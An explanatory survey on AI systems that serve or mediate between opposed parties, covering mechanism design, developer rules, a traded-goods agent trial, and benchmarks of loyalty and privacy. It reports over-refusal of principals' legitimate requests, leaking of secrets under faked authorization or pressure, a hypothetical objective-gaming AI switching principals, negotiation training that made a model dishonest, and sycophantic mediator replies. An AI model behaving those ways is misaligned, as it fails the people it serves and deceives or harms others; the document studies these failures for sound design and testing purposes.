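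Removing every incentive to lie can greatly reduce the average reward to raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k raters, no method that removes every such incentive can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward. (One step of the proof assumes at least four raters.) Suppose each of ten raters has a different favorite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all ten have the same second choice, worth nearly 1 to everyone. Picking one rater's favorite, even if that rater is chosen at random, gives a total reward of about 1, while picking the shared second choice would give almost 10.

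If a model follows one randomly chosen person's preferences instead of maximizing total welfare, there is no limit to how much welfare can be lost in the worst case, because a small group may care intensely about something that everyone else mildly opposes. Real disagreements may be less extreme. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from their choices in four areas and calculated the loss in each, measuring welfare as the improvement over choosing at random. The loss was 15.7% for allocating kidneys, 26.0% for chatbot answers, 31.0% for distributing donated food and 41.8% for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Losses were larger where majorities were narrower.

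When two parties are wholly opposed and have equal weights, following one at random does not lower their total utility, which is the same whoever wins. If they are only partly opposed, a random choice can miss a compromise that both would prefer, such as a draw in chess.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that only approximately removes the incentive to lie but can come much closer to the best average. They estimate how much each rater values each feature of an answer, such as detail or humor, and take the median across raters for each feature. To allow for errors, they train the model to do well under the least favorable estimates that fit the data. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks towards zero as each rater makes more comparisons.

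The method assumes that the model can vary each feature independently, but in practice more detail may leave less room for humor. It also assumes that the median is close to the average, which is doubtful when groups are opposed. If 51% of raters mildly want more humor and 49% strongly want less, the median falls on the side of the 51%. Because the method disregards how strongly raters feel, a minority can't win by exaggerating, but a minority with much more at stake also gets no extra weight.

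### Choosing how to get the information

Verifiable evidence is usually the best option, because it works even when the parties are wholly opposed. Suppose an inspector grades cars from A to D, and sellers can either show their grade or keep it private. Once owners of A cars show theirs, buyers know that a silent seller has a B or worse, so owners of B cars show theirs too, and soon only owners of D cars stay silent. This requires that every seller can get a grade cheaply. If silent sellers' cars later turn out to be as good as everyone else's, the grades are probably too hard to get, and the AI has been penalizing honest people for their silence.

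A party that can't prove a claim can back it up by doing something that would be harder or more expensive if the claim were false. A warranty might cost the seller of a sound car $200 on average and the seller of a faulty one $1,500. If offering it raises the price by $800, only sellers of sound cars benefit. If cars sold with a warranty break down as often as cars sold without one, buyers can no longer use it to tell which cars are sound.

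Sealed reports stop each party from tailoring its lies to what the other has said. This would help with Adjusted Winner, where a firm that knows the other's points can gain by shifting its own. Sealing doesn't stop parties from shading their bids, as the trading example showed. If one side's offers are repeatedly just inside the other's secret limit, the AI may be leaking information. If parties often make a deal on their own the day after talks fail, they have little reason to be honest with the AI next time.

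A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule charges each party the amount its report causes the others to lose. If the rater who prefers detail reports dishonestly to switch the model from answer a to answer b, she gains 0.25 but must pay 0.5, because the other rater loses 0.5. If she reports honestly, the model keeps answer a and she pays nothing.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes methods that pay raters when nobody can check their answers directly. One method, peer prediction, rewards people for answers that help predict what others will report. Such payments have to be worth more to a rater than influencing the model, so they could be very expensive when the raters belong to opposed groups. Raters can also agree in advance to give the same answer, so unusually high agreement on difficult questions is a warning sign.

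Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical. Payments also require the AI to measure everyone's interests in money, which gives richer parties more influence. If the wealthier side wins most disputes, including those where the other side clearly has more at stake, the payments reflect wealth instead of need.

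## Deciding between one shared AI and one for each side

Parties who won't trust a shared AI with the truth can each use their own. The car's seller can tell hers that she would accept $12,000, the buyer can tell his that he would pay $14,000, and neither AI has any reason to reveal its side's figure to the other. Both might be copies of one model with the same instruction, "help the side you act for". Lawyers work this way, and AI developers have published similar rules. But two such AIs can miss gains that a shared AI would find, and the side with the better model tends to get the better price.

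### One rule but two rankings

The instruction doesn't rank any outcomes until someone says which side the AI acts for. If R stands for the rule, then

R(seller) = u_seller and R(buyer) = u_buyer.

The two copies therefore rank prices in opposite orders. Under this rule, an AI that acts for both has two utility functions, and it must combine them before it can choose a price.

Philosophers have argued over a rule with the same structure, ethical egoism, which holds that everyone ought to pursue their own interests. In *Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism* (1957), Brian Medlin argued that it is inconsistent. Someone who preaches egoism to everybody, he said, expresses the wish that he himself come out on top and also that Tom, Dick and Harry each come out on top, and these wishes can't all come true.

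Jesse Kalin's *In Defense of Egoism* (1970) replies with an example from chess. A player may see that her opponent's best move is to put her in check. She can think he ought to make that move without wanting him to, and she has no reason to point it out. The judgments about what each player ought to do conflict only if thinking that someone ought to do something means wanting them to do it.

Kalin's reply works for the two copies, because the seller's copy can work out that the buyer's copy ought to open at $12,100 and still hope that it opens higher. The reply doesn't help a shared AI, which sets the price itself and so has to prefer some price to the others. If its designers tell it to get each side its best price, they give it the incompatible wishes that Medlin described.

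A developer that publishes the rule for everyone looks more like Medlin's preacher, but isn't one of the players. A tennis umpire can want both players to try their hardest without wanting both to win. Similarly, the developer wants a certain kind of contest, and whether that is good to want depends on how the contest affects everyone involved.

In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also takes account of the AI's effects on other people. Two nations' AIs could be perfectly aligned in the direct sense while each prepared a first strike against the other. Korinek and Balwit argue that better engineering can solve direct alignment problems, but that social alignment depends more on governance because it usually fails when individual goals conflict with the group's.

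Designers also have to be careful about how they write the rule into an objective. If the objective is "satisfy my principal, whoever that is", an AI could score well by switching to a principal who is easier to please. The seller's AI, for example, might score higher by working for a buyer who would be happy with any price below $13,900. Designers can prevent this by fixing the principal's identity at the start, so that the AI's objective is to help this particular seller.

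### How lawyers handle opposed clients

Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under these rules, a lawyer can't represent both sides of a lawsuit, even if both agree. Outside court, a lawyer may act for clients with conflicting interests if she reasonably believes she can represent each of them competently and diligently, no law forbids it, and each gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. The official comments allow joint representation when the clients' interests are generally aligned, as when several entrepreneurs set up a business together, but not in a negotiation between clients whose interests are fundamentally antagonistic.

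Clients who share a lawyer give up some protection. The lawyer generally can't withhold one client's relevant information from the other, and if the clients later sue each other, attorney-client privilege probably won't stop what they told the lawyer from being used as evidence. If the arrangement breaks down, the lawyer will ordinarily have to stop acting for both. A shared AI raises the same problem. If the seller tells it that her minimum is $12,000, it must either harm her by using that figure to help the buyer or fail the buyer by ignoring it.

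A lawyer can also serve as a neutral mediator, representing neither side. She has to tell anyone without a lawyer that she doesn't represent them. When the parties have a lot to fight over, this role suits a shared AI better than joint representation does, because neither party expects a mediator to be loyal.

If a conflict of interest bars one lawyer from a case, it generally bars everyone else in her firm too. Opposing parties therefore usually can't hire two lawyers from the same firm, but they can easily end up with two copies of the same AI model. The analogy is imperfect, since copies don't share files or memories unless someone connects them. But they do share a developer, which earns money from both sides and could favor one. They also share weaknesses, so a buyer who finds an argument that reliably gets his own copy to concede can try it on the seller's.

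In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt draws on the law of agency, which covers anyone who acts on another's behalf. Human agents often know more than their principals, have to use discretion, and may be disloyal. Kolt finds the same problems in AI agents, but he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. An estate agent who betrays a client can lose her commission and her license, but those penalties don't deter an AI. Kolt proposes new rules and technical tools to support inclusivity, visibility and liability. For opposed parties, visibility would have to include knowing whom the other side's agent acts for.

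### What AI developers' rules require

Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes close to the lawyers' model. In the January 2026 text, Askell and Carlsmith list three types of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. The other side in a negotiation is not a principal, even if it is another copy of Claude. Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" while not "representing their interests in the negotiation". It should treat instructions in the other side's messages as information. If a buyer writes "tell me her lowest price", the seller's Claude can use that as information about the buyer but need not answer.

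The constitution adds a duty of honesty that applies to both sides. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", although it may keep things to itself. The seller's Claude can refuse to reveal her minimum, but it can't claim that the minimum is $13,800. This wouldn't prevent every missed deal, because an AI can still ask for more than its principal's minimum without lying.

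An honest AI puts a seller at a disadvantage against one that bluffs in some cases, but a reputation for honesty also lets her AI prove things that she couldn't. If buyers know that Claude won't lie, they have reason to believe it when it says it has seen the receipt for a rebuilt engine. They have less reason to believe a claim it is only passing on from the seller, because she could have lied to Claude.

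The division between principals and everyone else is less clear when a business has an AI deal with its customers. If a car dealer builds a sales assistant on Claude, the dealer is an operator and the buyer is a user, so both are principals, and they want different prices. The constitution generally gives operators more trust than users, but it calls this "not a strict hierarchy" and gives users some protections that operators can't remove. The assistant is therefore more like a dealer's employee with duties to customers than an agent who serves both equally. Buyers may not realize this. The Model Rules forbid a lawyer to imply that she is disinterested when dealing with someone who has no lawyer, and a similar rule would make sense for sales assistants.

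OpenAI revised its published rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the rules around five values, starting with "faithfulness to human intent". The company describes this value as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This value doesn't settle whom to help when people want opposite things, so the Spec also relies on a chain of command. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. The value of care covers people outside the chain, because it includes attending to the circumstances of anyone affected.

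*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under OpenAI's Spec, a model may take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the chain of command is "fundamentally unchanged" from the previous version. He regrets that controlling side effects, previously a rule nobody could override, is now a default that users can explicitly override. This could weaken protection for people on the other side of a dispute, though it may change little in practice. He also quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". A shared AI runs this risk whenever it imposes a compromise that neither party has chosen.

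A chain of command works best when the opposed parties have different ranks. The 2025 version of the Spec noted that users' goals "may not align with the developer's goals", and gave the developer's instructions priority. OpenAI (2025) told the model to follow the later of two conflicting instructions of the same rank. This rule is sensible when one person changes their mind, but if a buyer and a seller were both users in the same chat, whoever typed last would set the price.

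### What happened when one side had a better model

Two AIs can follow the same rule with unequal skill. Anthropic tested the effect of unequal models in Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in Slack without consulting the people they represented.

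Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one version, an all-Opus one, was real. The participants exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total. They had to fill in a survey before they learned which version was real.

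Opus negotiated better prices than Haiku for both sellers and buyers. Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two versions of the market. On average, an item sold for $2.68 more when Opus represented the seller and $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

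Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals each. A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller, but an extra deal can benefit both. Some of these deals may have replaced ones that participants with Haiku would have made, though, since everyone was competing for the same goods and budgets.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06, though averages on a scale like this can hide unfairness because deals that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out. Participants also ranked their results from the four versions. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Random choices would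 produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. So a party may not be able to make up for a weak model with better instructions.

A trial like this can show that agents can trade real goods for real people. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, it is also good evidence that the choice of model caused the difference in prices. It is much weaker evidence about disputes between opponents, because the participants were colleagues who had volunteered and the typical item sold for $12. One participant asked his agent to be nice because he would be dealing with coworkers. Nobody was trying to trick the other side's agent into revealing a secret. Companies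 bargaining over large contracts would have reason to try, which could widen the gap between models or expose weaknesses in even the better one.

### When loyal agents make both sides worse off

Sourbut and colleagues use the term "delegation games" for situations where several people each hand their decisions to an AI and the AIs then deal with each other. These games can go wrong because an AI doesn't do what the person it represents wants (a failure of control) or because the AIs don't work well together (a failure of cooperation). Either failure can come from the wrong preferences or from a lack of ability.

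Giving each side an AI it fully controls doesn't ensure that the sides cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two perfectly loyal and capable AIs that can't make binding agreements both defect, and each principal gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. One side can't solve this by making its own AI less selfish, because a principal whose AI cooperates alone gets 0.

The choice of model can itself be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a buyer and a seller both start with Haiku, and upgrading to Opus costs $1 per deal. If the two price effects from Project Deal simply add up, each side's gain or loss is:

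| | Buyer keeps Haiku | Buyer upgrades to Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller keeps Haiku** | Seller 0, buyer 0 | Seller −$2.45, buyer +$1.45 |
| **Seller upgrades to Opus** | Seller +$1.68, buyer −$2.68 | Seller −$0.77, buyer −$1.23 |

Each side does better by upgrading, whatever the other does. But when both upgrade, the price rises by only 23 cents, and each side has paid a dollar. The upgrades are worthwhile for the two sides together only if better models lead to more or better deals.

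AIs may have ways to cooperate that people lack. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other before acting. Suppose both sides submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Both programs cooperate, and each side gets 3. If one side submits anything else, the other side's program defects and the side that switched gets at most 1, so neither has reason to switch.

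Two copies of a language model could not easily cooperate this way. Each side would need proof of which model and instructions the other was using, but keeping instructions private is much of the reason for having separate agents. Exact matching is also fragile, since a one-word difference would lead to defection. A more practical approach is to let the agents sign contracts that a court or platform will enforce. None of this helps wholly opposed parties, because there are no joint gains for their agents to find.

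Cooperation between agents can also hurt outsiders, as when firms fix prices, and it can even hurt the parties the agents represent. If two copies of a model both tend to split the difference, they may quickly settle on $13,000 when the seller could have got $13,700.

### What a shared AI adds, and what it needs

A shared AI can directly pick the best joint outcome, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and it can spare the parties the losses from fighting.

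To get these benefits, the parties have to agree on how the AI should weigh their interests. Each will compare any proposal with its fallback, which is how well it expects to do if each side has its own AI. Suppose companies A and B are in a lawsuit over 100 points of utility, and litigating with separate AIs would cost each company 10. If A has the better model and a 60% chance of winning, it expects 50 from litigation and B expects 30. A shared AI can save the 20 points of costs, and the Nash rule splits the savings equally, giving A 60 and B 40.

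Sharing an AI therefore doesn't remove the advantage of access to a better one. Wider access to good models would reduce that advantage by making the two sides' fallbacks more equal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for AI "that more people can access, understand, and help shape". A court could go further and require both sides to use the same model.

The parties also need to trust the shared AI, which may be harder than agreeing on weights. A tiny change in the weights can give one side the entire gain from a sale, and neither party could easily detect it from outside. Whoever can update the AI has power over both parties. A party with its own AI can also miss flaws, as participants in Project Deal couldn't tell when they had a weak agent. But a hidden flaw in a shared AI can systematically favor the opponent, and the disadvantaged party has no adviser of its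 own to check the proposal.

Many disputes call for both kinds of AI. Each party has its own AI, which knows that party's secrets and advises only that party, and a neutral AI receives confidential reports from both advisers and proposes terms. This resembles mediation in which both sides bring lawyers. The neutral AI can look for joint gains without owing loyalty to either party, and each adviser can check the proposal before its party accepts. The advisers will still slant their reports when that helps their own side, so the neutral AI remains subject to the limits that Myerson and Satterthwaite found.

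### Competing AIs that advise someone else

Separate AIs can also help a third person make a decision. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user who consults several AIs, each with an objective different from the user's. They prove that if the user's utility function is close to a weighted average of the AIs' utility functions, with no negative weights, competition among the AIs can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned AI would.

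Suppose a patient is choosing between two drugs and no treatment, and asks an AI from each drug's maker for advice. Each AI scores the options by their benefit to the patient, but adds 4 points to its own company's drug and subtracts 4 from its rival's.

| | Patient | First maker's AI | Second maker's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Second drug | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| No treatment | 5 | 5 | 5 |

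Neither AI shares the patient's preferences, but the average of their utilities exactly matches the patient's utility. Any change that benefits the patient raises this average, so it must benefit at least one of the AIs. If the patient is about to choose the first drug but the second is better, the second maker's AI gains by explaining why.

This fails if the AIs share a bias. If both companies would rather sell any drug than none, the patient's utility may fall outside the range of possible averages, and it might be that neither AI has a reason to mention that the patient needs no treatment. Adding AIs with different biases makes the condition easier to meet. The model also assumes that the AIs' makers commit in advance to how their AIs will respond to what they know. That is a demanding assumption, since companies can change their models at any time.

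The theorem doesn't apply when the two sides are wholly opposed, so it can't justify trials in which a judge hears from two such sides. The plaintiff and the defendant each want to win whatever the facts are. A weighted average of their utilities therefore favors the same side in every case, or neither, while a good judge wants the verdict to depend on the facts. Courts can still learn from opposed lawyers because the lawyers have to produce evidence and face penalties for lying.

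### Choosing an arrangement

The right arrangement depends on how opposed the parties are across all the outcomes the AI could bring about, including a settlement. A lawsuit belongs in the third row of this table while the parties can still settle, and in the last row once only a verdict can resolve it.

| How opposed the parties are | Example | Arrangement | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
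| They want the same things | Two owners who want their robot to clean the house the same way | One shared AI | Who can change its instructions |
| They mostly agree, with some conflicts | Two founders setting up a company | One shared AI, if both give informed consent | The weights or compromise rule, what stays private, and how either can leave |
| They would both gain from a deal but have secrets to protect | A car sale, or a lawsuit before trial | One AI for each side, plus a neutral AI that proposes terms | The fallback, sealed reports, and access to comparable models |
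| They would both suffer badly if their AIs competed | Two nations that could each gain by attacking first | One shared AI, or separate AIs bound by an enforceable agreement | How each side can verify what the AIs do, and whether the losing side would still keep to the deal |
| They are wholly opposed | A chess match, or the verdict in a trial | One AI for each side, with a neutral referee | The rules of the contest, and access to comparable models |

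## Testing the system before opposed parties rely on it

An arrangement that looks fair in theory can still fail if the AI reveals one side's secrets or yields to whichever side presses hardest. Researchers have tested language models for these faults and tried them as mediators between people. Designers can draw on this work, but they also need their own tests because the main benchmarks don't check how an AI weighs opposed interests.

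### Taking instructions from several people

Yang and colleagues tried 26 models on Muses-Bench, a benchmark in which one AI works for several simulated employees. It has three tasks:

- **Instructions:** Up to ten employees, each with a stated level of authority, make requests at once. The AI chooses which to follow, and a separate set of cases tests how well it carries them out.
- **Private data:** The AI guards restricted information, such as a salary database, over as many as ten rounds of conversation. It has a list of who may see the data, and in most versions someone else tries to get it by faking authorization, applying pressure or playing a role.
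- **Scheduling:** The AI finds a meeting time. In half the cases everyone gives their availability at the start, and in the other half the AI has to ask.

The score for choosing instructions is

2 × requests correctly accepted / (requests accepted + requests it should have accepted).

If an AI accepts four requests, three of them correctly, when it should have accepted five, it scores 6/9, or 67%. The other scores are plain success rates. These are the results for five of the models:

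| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping data private | Serving authorized users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GLM-5.3 had the best average of all 26. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked data, but 40% of the time it failed to give authorized users what they asked for. An AI that refuses everyone would never leak data, so each of the two middle columns means little without the other.

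Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 86% to 62% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The conflict may not explain the whole drop. When the researchers removed the competing requests from the conflict cases, Qwen3-30B improved by 11 points, but GPT-5.2 barely changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse.

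Privacy scores tended to fall as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7% in the first round and 91.1% by the tenth. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.6% to 77.8%, and its decline was three times as large with other users present as when it was alone with the same attacker. GPT-5.2, by contrast, leaked in 32% of conversations alone with an attacker and in none with others present. Designers therefore can't assume that an AI that keeps secrets in one of these settings will keep them in the other.

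Scheduling was the hardest task, mainly because the AI had to keep track of several people. When a single organizer spoke for everyone, four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 points. In one failure, Llama 3 70B announced a consensus on 10:30 after a participant had said he could only make 11:00 or 14:00. A mediator that made the same mistake could announce a settlement that one side had rejected.

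Yang and colleagues fix the priorities in advance, so a model could score 100% on every task and still have no sensible way to divide the $2,000 gain from the car sale.

### Staying loyal to one side

An AI that acts for one party has to withstand pressure from the other. Li and Shi, whose used-car example showed an AI giving away its seller's minimum, built the 75-item PrincipalBench to measure this. It covers six kinds of failure:

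- **Leakage:** telling the other side a secret.
- **Capitulation:** giving up the principal's position under pressure.
- **Posture:** hinting that the principal is eager or in a hurry.
- **Authoring:** putting a secret in a document, such as a car listing that says "willing to take $12k".
- **Moderation:** exposing a third person's secrets, for example by naming the other witnesses to an incident.
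- **Over-refusal:** refusing the principal's own reasonable requests, such as summarizing her notes.

Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the items under three sets of instructions, and repeated the whole test five times. Nine models failed between 5.5% and 19.5% of the time. GLM-4.6 failed 46% of the time, GPT-5 mini 54%, GPT-5 71% and Qwen3.5-27B 75%. The worst three mostly failed by refusing too much. They missed legitimate requests in 67% of conversations and leaked in 3%, while the best nine missed requests in 14% and leaked in 12%. These rates depend on the mix of items. Li and Shi deliberately included many cooperative requests in the set they drew the 36 from, so the models that refuse too much would have had lower failure rates on a test with more hostile questions.

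The first remedy is a prompt with seven rules. Under one, the AI must treat the other side as a stranger whose claims it can't verify. Under another, it must refuse without saying what it is withholding, because "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is one. In single runs, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12% but raised GPT-5 mini's from 44% to 76%. The rules also made AIs mistake their own principal for the opponent. In a separate set of 12 cooperative requests, this mistake caused nine refusals. Labeling each message with the reader's role reduced that to three.

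The second remedy trains a small model to imitate the word-by-word predictions of a larger one that has the rules in its prompt. It lowered the average number of failures for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108, but the improvement almost disappeared when a different AI judged the same conversations. More rounds of training mostly reduced one kind of failure while increasing another. A second round cut the Qwen model's leaks from 13 to 9 but raised its over-refusals from 32 to 35. For a Llama model, going from one round to three cut over-refusals from 25 to 15 but raised leaks from 3 to 7.

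Li and Shi conclude that this trade-off is a structural limit, since none of the methods they tried kept both rates low at once. That conclusion seems too strong, because most of their training experiments used small models, and GLM-5.3 did well on both privacy and service in Muses-Bench, although the list of authorized users made that task easier.

Training an AI to bargain hard may also make it less honest. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Designers who compare agents only by the prices they negotiate could choose a dishonest one.

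### Mediating differences of opinion

The best-known test of an AI mediator concerns opinions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) studied 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Its system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

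People in small groups, usually of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to simulate an election, with a voting method that prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote. Members then criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it.

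In 75 groups, one extra member acted as a human mediator, writing statements and earning a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. That is a modest lead over mediators who were trained for the task but weren't professionals.

Discussion through the AI also brought groups closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

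In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that minorities should have guaranteed influence in every possible deliberation, which a good average doesn't provide.

In a later trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit didn't move.

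A group can endorse a statement because it has very little content. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that this could happen if the system sought approval from much larger groups. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

Wording that both sides share can help when they differ in opinion. Two people who disagree about the voting age, for example, can both accept a fair account of the arguments without giving anything up. But shared wording can't help a buyer and a seller with the price, because they can't both have the same $500.

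### Mediating disputes over a prize

In sales and disputes, AI mediators have mostly helped by finding issues to settle other than the main thing the parties are competing for. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half the experiment, after a pair reached a deal, an AI interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it.

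Both parties accepted the AI's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and added terms such as a payment date or who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the original agreements had included anything besides the price. People who received a proposal rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who kept their first deal.

The timing makes it safer to be honest. A buyer who urgently needs the domain hides her deadline while haggling, because the seller could charge more if he knew. Once they have settled the price, she can reveal the deadline, since either of them can insist on keeping the original deal.

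The stakes were low, and the researchers told participants that they weren't competing with each other for the bonus. The pairs who kept their first deal weren't interviewed, so some of the other pairs' extra satisfaction may have come from the attention they got in the interview.

Heated disputes are harder. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play a seller arguing with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. The buyer and seller could negotiate a refund, apologies and the removal of bad reviews. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with an untrained human mediator. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

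Sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator's messages. The AI suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The AI's advantage in the two sides' combined score grew as their priorities diverged, for instance when one cared most about the refund and the other about the reviews. This result narrowly missed statistical significance. If both sides care only about the refund, there is nothing to trade. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's stated priorities, which a mediator in a real dispute would have to discover.

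An AI that talks to each side in private can harden their positions by being too agreeable. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students talked with either an AI or a professional mediator to prepare for a dispute between roommates. Trust and confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups, but 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. The disputed issues became slightly more important to students who talked to the AI and less important to those who talked to a professional. New instructions reduced the AI's affirmations to 16.8% of its messages. The roommates were fictional and no negotiation followed, so the study can't show whether the extra affirmation would have prevented an agreement.

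### Swap the parties

Designers can test their system on invented disputes in which they know what each side wants. The simplest test is to swap the parties' names and leave everything else the same. The outcome shouldn't change.

They should then exchange the parties' circumstances. Suppose the car's seller has another offer of $12,400 and the buyer would pay up to $14,000. An AI that splits the gain equally proposes $13,200. After the exchange, the seller has no other offer and would accept $12,000, but the buyer can get an equally good car elsewhere for $13,600. The AI should now propose $12,800, which is $200 below $13,000, just as the first price was $200 above it. If it proposes $13,000 instead, it is favoring sellers.

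*Debate-to-Detect* (2025) describes a similar check on an AI system that stages debates to judge news stories. The researchers changed the speaking order and the labels on the two sides for 200 stories and measured how much the scores moved.

Swapping the parties' names, roles or sides reveals whether the AI prefers a particular name, role or side. The test needs many runs because a language model's answers vary. An AI that favors sellers 55% of the time will often look fair in 50 trials, and even in 400 trials the bias would be barely distinguishable from chance.

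The test misses any fault that hurts both sides equally, so an AI that always recommends going to court would pass. Designers can also miss a bias in something they forgot to swap, such as writing style. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English.

### Rescale one party's utilities

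One way to check a compromise rule is to multiply one party's stated utilities by ten. If the outcome changes, the AI is relying on a hidden exchange rate between the parties. Designers should also test whether a language model responds to stronger wording. For example, one company could call a delivery date "important" in one run and "absolutely vital" in the next, while the facts stay the same. A different outcome shows that the AI rewards exaggeration.

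An AI that ignores what the parties say they want also passes the rescaling test. Designers can catch this by reversing one party's stated priorities, which should change the outcome whenever there is something to trade. Rescaling can't show whether an exchange rate is fair either, because an AI that gives a drummer's fun the same importance as a student's exam may pass every time.

### Change who speaks first and how forcefully

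Speaking order can greatly affect an agent's influence in a debate. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied debates among three AI agents, one more capable than the other two. The more capable agent's influence on the group's final answer was 21 percentage points higher when it spoke first than when it spoke last.

Designers can run each dispute twice, switching which party speaks first, and compare the two results. Averaging them can hide a bias toward the first speaker. If the AI gives 60% of the gain to whoever speaks first, each side gets 50% on average, but neither result is fair.

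To test whether forcefulness sways the system, designers can have one party switch from polite requests to ultimatums while the facts stay the same. They can also give one party a grander job title. When Yang and colleagues gave junior employees the highest authority and said that titles didn't count, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while the accuracy of three other models hardly changed.

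These tests show whether the AI responds to manner instead of substance. They don't detect a steady bias that doesn't depend on manner, and an AI can pass them by being too rigid. Someone who says "I'll lose my home" may be applying pressure or reporting a fact, so some test cases should include new evidence that ought to change the AI's answer.

### Search for outcomes better for both

Suppose the AI proposes a car sale at $13,000 with delivery next week. Friday delivery would be worth $300 more to the buyer and would cost the seller $100. A price of $13,200 with Friday delivery would leave each $100 better off, so the AI has missed a gain for both. In an invented dispute, a computer can check every combination of terms for improvements like this.

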